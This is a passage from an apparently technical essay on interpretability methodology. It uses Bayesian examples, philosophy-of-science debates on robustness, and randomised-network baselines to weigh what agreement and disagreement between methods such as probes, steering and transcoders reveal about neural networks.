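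The largest model, Qwen3-14B Instruct, seems a cleaner case because its probe still worked on new verbs. The model chose the correct one of two paraphrases for 58.3% of the "promised" sentences, compared with 100% for the probe. Averaged over both orders of the options, the model's accuracy on these sentences was 93.8%, so most of the gap probably came from the order in which the options appeared. Lu and colleagues had ruled out this explanation based on the small model, and they conclude that a larger model does not close the gap.

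### Follow-ups that favour the expected answer

The researcher usually chooses which assumption to test after seeing the conflict, and may keep trying new edits until one gives the expected answer, possibly by luck. If each follow-up has a 5% chance of showing an effect that isn't there, ten independent follow-ups have about a 40% chance of showing at least one such effect.

Positive controls are open to the same bias if researchers ask for them only when a result is unwelcome. They then treat a failed steering experiment as uninterpretable but a successful one with the same setup as a discovery. *SteerCheck* (2026) avoids part of this problem by fixing its positive controls before looking at the data that would confirm or refute them. It argues that a negative audit can't be interpreted until researchers have shown that something can pass it. Three of its four test cases passed, but none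 passed robustly when the analysis allowed for a modest departure from its statistical assumptions.

Han and colleagues also fixed their thresholds in advance, and before running the activation swap they decided to do no further interventions, whatever the result. When one group of probes failed its training checks, they wrote new rules for that group and labelled the results exploratory. Their record of these decisions is not public, so readers have to trust their account of the order of events.

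## Whether disagreement tells more than agreement

Most scientists trust a result more when several methods agree on it, but a conflict can lead researchers to an unchecked assumption that agreement would have hidden. An experiment on a neural network tests a hypothesis about the model, such as "this MLP block represents name order". It also relies on assumptions about the method, such as "this patch does not open a dormant pathway". Agreement or conflict between two results changes our confidence in both the hypothesis and the assumptions, usually by different amounts.

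### Confidence in the hypothesis

Suppose that two methods each give the right answer 80% of the time, and that the hypothesis is initially as likely to be true as false. If the methods err independently, both return "yes" with probability $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$ when the hypothesis is true and $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$ when it is false. After two positive results, the probability of the hypothesis is

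$$\frac{0.64}{0.64 + 0.04} \approx 0.94 .$$

The errors may not be independent. Suppose that with probability $c$ one method simply copies the other's answer. The probability then becomes

$$\frac{0.8c + 0.64(1-c)}{c + 0.68(1-c)} .$$

| How often one method copies the other | How often they agree | Hypothesis after two positive results |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 68% | 0.94 |
| Half the time | 84% | 0.86 |
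| Always | 100% | 0.80 |

Interpretability methods often share data, which makes them more likely to agree but makes their agreement weaker evidence. For example, a probe and a mean difference computed from the same labelled conversations will probably agree on the wrong variable if the labels don't distinguish truth from the expected answer.

If two methods are each right 80% of the time, err independently and give different answers, the probability of the hypothesis stays at 0.5, because that pair of answers has probability 0.16 whether the hypothesis is true or false. This depends on the two being equally accurate. If the method that answered "yes" is right 95% of the time and the other 80%, the probability rises to 0.83.

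So far, agreement looks much more informative, but researchers usually have one result before they get the other. After a single positive result, the hypothesis has a probability of 0.8. A second positive result raises that by 14 percentage points, while a negative one lowers it by 30. The conflicting result changes the probability more because it is less expected. The two results are equally strong as evidence, since each changes the odds by a factor of four, from 4 to 1 to either 16 to 1 or 1 to 1.

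### Confidence in the methods

Now suppose that each method is right 95% of the time if the assumptions behind both hold. If they don't hold, one of the methods, we don't know which, is no better than a coin flip. The assumptions are as likely to hold as not. If they hold, the methods disagree with probability $2 \times 0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.095$. If they fail, the methods disagree half the time. The probability that the assumptions hold is therefore

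$$\frac{0.095}{0.095 + 0.5} \approx 0.16 \quad\text{after disagreement, and}\quad \frac{0.905}{0.905 + 0.5} \approx 0.64 \quad\text{after agreement.}$$

| | Assumptions hold | Hypothesis is true |
|---|---|---|
| Before the experiments | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both methods return "yes" | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| The methods disagree | 0.16 | 0.50 |

In this example, we learn more about the methods when they disagree and more about the model when they agree. We can also learn about the model from a disagreement if we know which method might be unreliable. If only the method that returned "no" could be answering by coin flip, the hypothesis still has a probability of 0.88 despite the conflict.

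These results depend on how accurate the methods are when their assumptions hold. If each method is then right only 80% of the time, two methods still disagree in 32% of cases, and a conflict lowers the probability that the assumptions hold only to 0.39.

### Conflicts that teach, and conflicts that don't

The best argument for studying conflicts is that methods have agreed even when a conclusion was wrong. In Othello-GPT, the nonlinear probes and the edits based on them agreed, but the conclusion that the board representation was essentially nonlinear was wrong. In the planted XOR network, the cross-layer transcoder's graph passed an ordinary ablation test, and only an edit between the two blocks exposed its error.

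Some conflicts are noise. Even with two methods that are each right 95% of the time, a researcher who makes 20 comparisons should expect about two disagreements.

When a conflict persists on new prompts, a researcher can nearly always find an assumption to blame. The table of conflict patterns in the previous section makes this easier by suggesting a likely one for each kind of conflict. The explanation should also predict something new, or it may only be an excuse. The "mine" and "yours" account of Othello-GPT did this, because it implied that linear probes for black and white would work on moves where black was about to play. The idea that later layers correct a single-layer edit to a story's mood has not yet passed a test of this kind.

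The well-known conflicts are an unrepresentative sample. Researchers write up a conflict when they have worked out its cause, and probably drop many others as failed experiments. A reader of the published cases will therefore overestimate how often a conflict leads to a discovery.

Selection can also weaken agreement as evidence. Suppose a researcher has a positive result from one method and then tries up to three versions of another, stopping when one agrees. If each version is 80% accurate with independent errors, at least one agrees 99% of the time when the hypothesis is true and 49% of the time when it is false. Agreement then raises the probability of the hypothesis to only 0.89, compared with 0.94 if the researcher had tried a single version and it had agreed. A reader who sees only the successful version will overrate the evidence.

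### Discordant evidence in the philosophy of science

Philosophers of science call a result robust if several methods with different background assumptions support it. The standard example is Jean Perrin's argument for atoms, which rested partly on measurements of Avogadro's number by many unrelated methods. Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, objects that evidence from several methods usually conflicts. He writes that robustness is then "worse than useless", because using several methods created the conflict.

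Stegenga separates two kinds of conflict. Results are inconsistent if one supports a claim and another supports its denial. They are incongruous if they differ so much in kind that we need further assumptions to compare them. His example is influenza. Clinicians who saw how outbreaks spread thought patients passed it on by contact, while some virologists, relying on animal studies and mathematical models, thought it could travel through the air. Health officials still had to decide which masks to buy, with no agreed way to combine the evidence.

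Many conflicts in interpretability are incongruous in this sense. For example, the truth probe in Gemma-2-9B had an AUROC of 0.98, and removing its direction changed 18.1% of the model's answers. No accepted formula converts one number into the other, so whether they conflict depends on how large an effect we should expect from removing the direction if the model uses the information.

Stegenga also compares mediocre experiments to invalid arguments, and suggests that several of them support a hypothesis no better than one does. This is too strong if the experiments are merely noisy. If two methods are each right 60% of the time, with independent errors, and both support a hypothesis, they raise its probability from 0.5 to 0.69. The comparison works better for experiments that would give the same result whether or not the hypothesis is true.

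Both sides of this debate cite the case of mesosomes, bag-shaped structures that appeared in early electron microscope images of bacteria and that biologists now regard as artefacts. Stegenga cites a study by Nicolas Rasmussen in which several methods of preparing samples all seemed to confirm that mesosomes were real. Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, cites Sylvia Culp's account, in which biologists exposed the artefact because mesosomes appeared only with some preparation methods. Historians still dispute the details, but the two accounts are compatible if several methods agreed at first and others later did not.

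### When a second instrument adds less

Stegenga doubts that anyone can measure how much support agreement provides. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, do measure it, under simplifying assumptions. In their model, an instrument is perfectly reliable with probability $r$. Otherwise it ignores the facts and returns a positive result with probability $a$. They ask whether two positive results are worth more from two independent instruments or from the same one. If both results concern the same prediction, two instruments are better exactly when

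$$1 - 2(1-a)(1-r) > 0 .$$

When $r$ and $a$ are both 0.2, the condition fails. If the prediction holds exactly when the hypothesis is true, and the hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.5, then two positive results from one instrument raise that probability to 0.88, while one from each of two instruments raises it to 0.84. An unreliable instrument would rarely return two positive results, so getting two is good evidence that the instrument works. When $r$ is 0.8 and $a$ is 0.5, two instruments are better, raising the probability to 0.99 compared with 0.94 for one.

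In interpretability, the important number is $a$, the chance that a method returns a positive result when it isn't working. Steering code with a bug will rarely change a model's answers in the predicted way, so repeated successes also show that the code works. A method that finds something in almost any network has a high $a$, so repeating it adds little evidence.

In an extreme case, a second positive result can lower confidence in the hypothesis. Suppose $r$ is 0.2, $a$ is 0.9, and the instrument tests two different predictions, each of which holds 30% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 10% of the time if it is false. Starting from 0.5, the probability of the hypothesis rises to 0.513 after one positive result, then falls to 0.506 after the second. The probability that the instrument is reliable falls from 0.2 to 0.05 and then to 0.015, because an instrument that confirms two unlikely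 predictions is probably giving positive results whether or not the predictions hold. Bovens and Hartmann prove that the second positive result always raises the probability of the hypothesis if each prediction is tested with a separate instrument.

Claveau (2013), in *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis*, later changed the model by replacing an unreliable instrument's random answers with a systematic bias. Varied evidence then regained its advantage when he compared fully independent sources with fully dependent ones, but not for every degree of partial independence. Claveau and Grenier conclude in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* that the idea that more varied evidence gives more support is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

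Bovens and Hartmann also consider the Duhem-Quine thesis, which holds that a failed prediction may be due to an error in the hypothesis or in the theory behind the instrument. They point out that Bayesian treatments usually assume the two are independent, although both may belong to the same larger theory. The linear representation hypothesis is an example of such a larger theory. It supports the use of steering and dictionary features, and it also makes it more likely that a given concept has its own direction. If steering along a direction fails, the result counts against both the claim about the concept and the method.

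### Agreement that rules out a rival

Schupbach thinks independence is the wrong test of whether methods differ enough for their agreement to matter. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains moving in water, and he then saw the same motion with other kinds of pollen and with ground minerals. These experiments were nearly identical, so a fault in one would have cast doubt on the others. They were still valuable because each ruled out another explanation, such as the unusual shape of the original pollen or a vital force in living matter.

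In Schupbach's account, a new method counts as different if the favoured hypothesis strongly predicts a positive result and some remaining rival strongly predicts a negative one. Suppose that earlier results leave the favoured hypothesis at 0.5, its main rival at 0.3 and the other explanations at 0.2. A positive result is nearly certain under the favoured hypothesis, nearly impossible under the rival and 50% likely under the others. A positive result then raises the favoured hypothesis to $0.5/(0.5+0.1) \approx 0.83$, while a negative result nearly rules it out and raises the rival to about 0.75. Both results are informative because the researcher chose a test for which the explanations predict different results.

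The coset account of group multiplication passed its tests partly because the tests ruled out few other explanations. The interventions had nearly the same effects on networks that cannot be comparing cosets.

Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, examines the limits of Schupbach's account when the agreeing methods are models rather than experiments. Transcoders are models in this sense. If a cross-layer and a per-layer transcoder give the same explanation of how the model processes a prompt, their agreement rules out errors specific to one design but not errors that both share, such as leaving out the causes of attention.

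### The disagreement problem in explainable AI

Tools that score how much each part of the input contributed to a model's output can also give conflicting answers. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna and colleagues (2022) interviewed data scientists about such tools and developed measures of how far two explanations differ. Of those interviewed, 84% said they encountered conflicting explanations in their daily work. Krishna and colleagues call for research into the causes and for principled ways to tell which explanation is reliable.

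Methods can give conflicting answers for the same reason that edge attribution patching misses some edges. A gradient-based score describes the effect of a small change to an input, while a removal-based score describes the effect of a large one, so the two can disagree even when both are correct. They agree on a linear function, where multiplying each input by its gradient gives the same score as setting the input to zero.

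*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes adding agreement between explanation methods to the training objective, so that the developer can control how much they disagree. Training might increase agreement by making the model closer to linear in its inputs. The methods' shared assumption would then be nearly true, and their explanations should be more accurate. But training might also find a model on which the methods give the same misleading answer. Because training would produce agreement in both cases, agreement on such a model is weaker evidence that the explanations are accurate than it would be on an ordinary model.

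When two input scores conflict, users often have no further test to run. Interpretability researchers with access to a model's activations can test two conflicting explanations by making an edit for which they predict different results.

### Agreement on random networks

In the calculations above, a failing method was equivalent to a coin flip, but it may instead return "yes" for almost any network. If both methods always return "yes" when the assumptions fail, and the other numbers from the 95% example stay the same, two positive results raise the probability of the hypothesis only to 0.65, not 0.98, and lower the probability that the assumptions hold from 0.5 to 0.31. Disagreement would prove that the assumptions hold, since the methods could not disagree otherwise. A shared bias of this kind therefore reverses the earlier conclusion about disagreement.

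The way to detect such a bias is to run the methods where the hypothesis is known to be false. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it pictures of people, and a standard analysis found brain regions that responded to the people's emotions. For neural networks, the paper proposes a test against random versions of the same network. A researcher computes a score $T$ on the trained network, such as a probe's accuracy, repeats the whole analysis on $B$ randomised networks to get scores $T_1, \dots, T_B$, and calculates

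$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of } T_b \text{ that are at least } T}{B + 1} .$$

Twenty randomised networks are enough for a result below 0.05, because $1/21 \approx 0.048$.

The paper applies the test to probes on BERT, an early language model from Google, using 100 randomised copies for comparison. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did far better than guessing at every layer of the trained model, but they were not statistically distinguishable from probes on the randomised copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers. The other layers also contain part-of-speech information, but much of it is already in the token embeddings and survives random layers.

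To test probes that predict a place's location from its name, the paper kept the trained embeddings of Pythia-160M and randomised only the later blocks. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates. The random blocks lowered this to about 38%, while the trained blocks raised it slightly, and by the last layers the trained model was clearly ahead. This comparison separates what the later blocks compute from the information already in the embeddings. The choice of random network matters, since randomising the embeddings as well would have tested a different claim.

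The formula works for any score, including the overlap between two methods' results, although the paper does not apply the test to pairs of methods. If a probe and a dictionary feature both detect sentiment in a trained model, they may both be responding to words such as "awful", which remain identifiable after random layers. Their agreement supports a claim about what the model has learned only if they agree more on the trained network than on random ones. This comparison won't catch every shared bias, because some may appear only in trained networks. The memorising transcoder, for example, needed an input that was repeated in training.

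Two methods can also disagree when neither is wrong. If either of two nodes can produce the answer alone, as with the OR gates in the planted circuits, a search may keep either one, so two searches might return circuits with nothing in common.

In another of the paper's examples, intervening on single nodes shows which circuit is correct. The network copies its input, which is 0 or 1, into two nodes, $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. If a researcher sets $A$ to 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only $B$ predicts 0. The same edit to $B$ rules out the circuit with only $A$, which leaves the circuit with both nodes. In a large network, the redundant paths may depend on the context, and nobody knows in advance which intervention will distinguish them. If both searches had returned $A$, the researcher would have had less reason to look for $B$.
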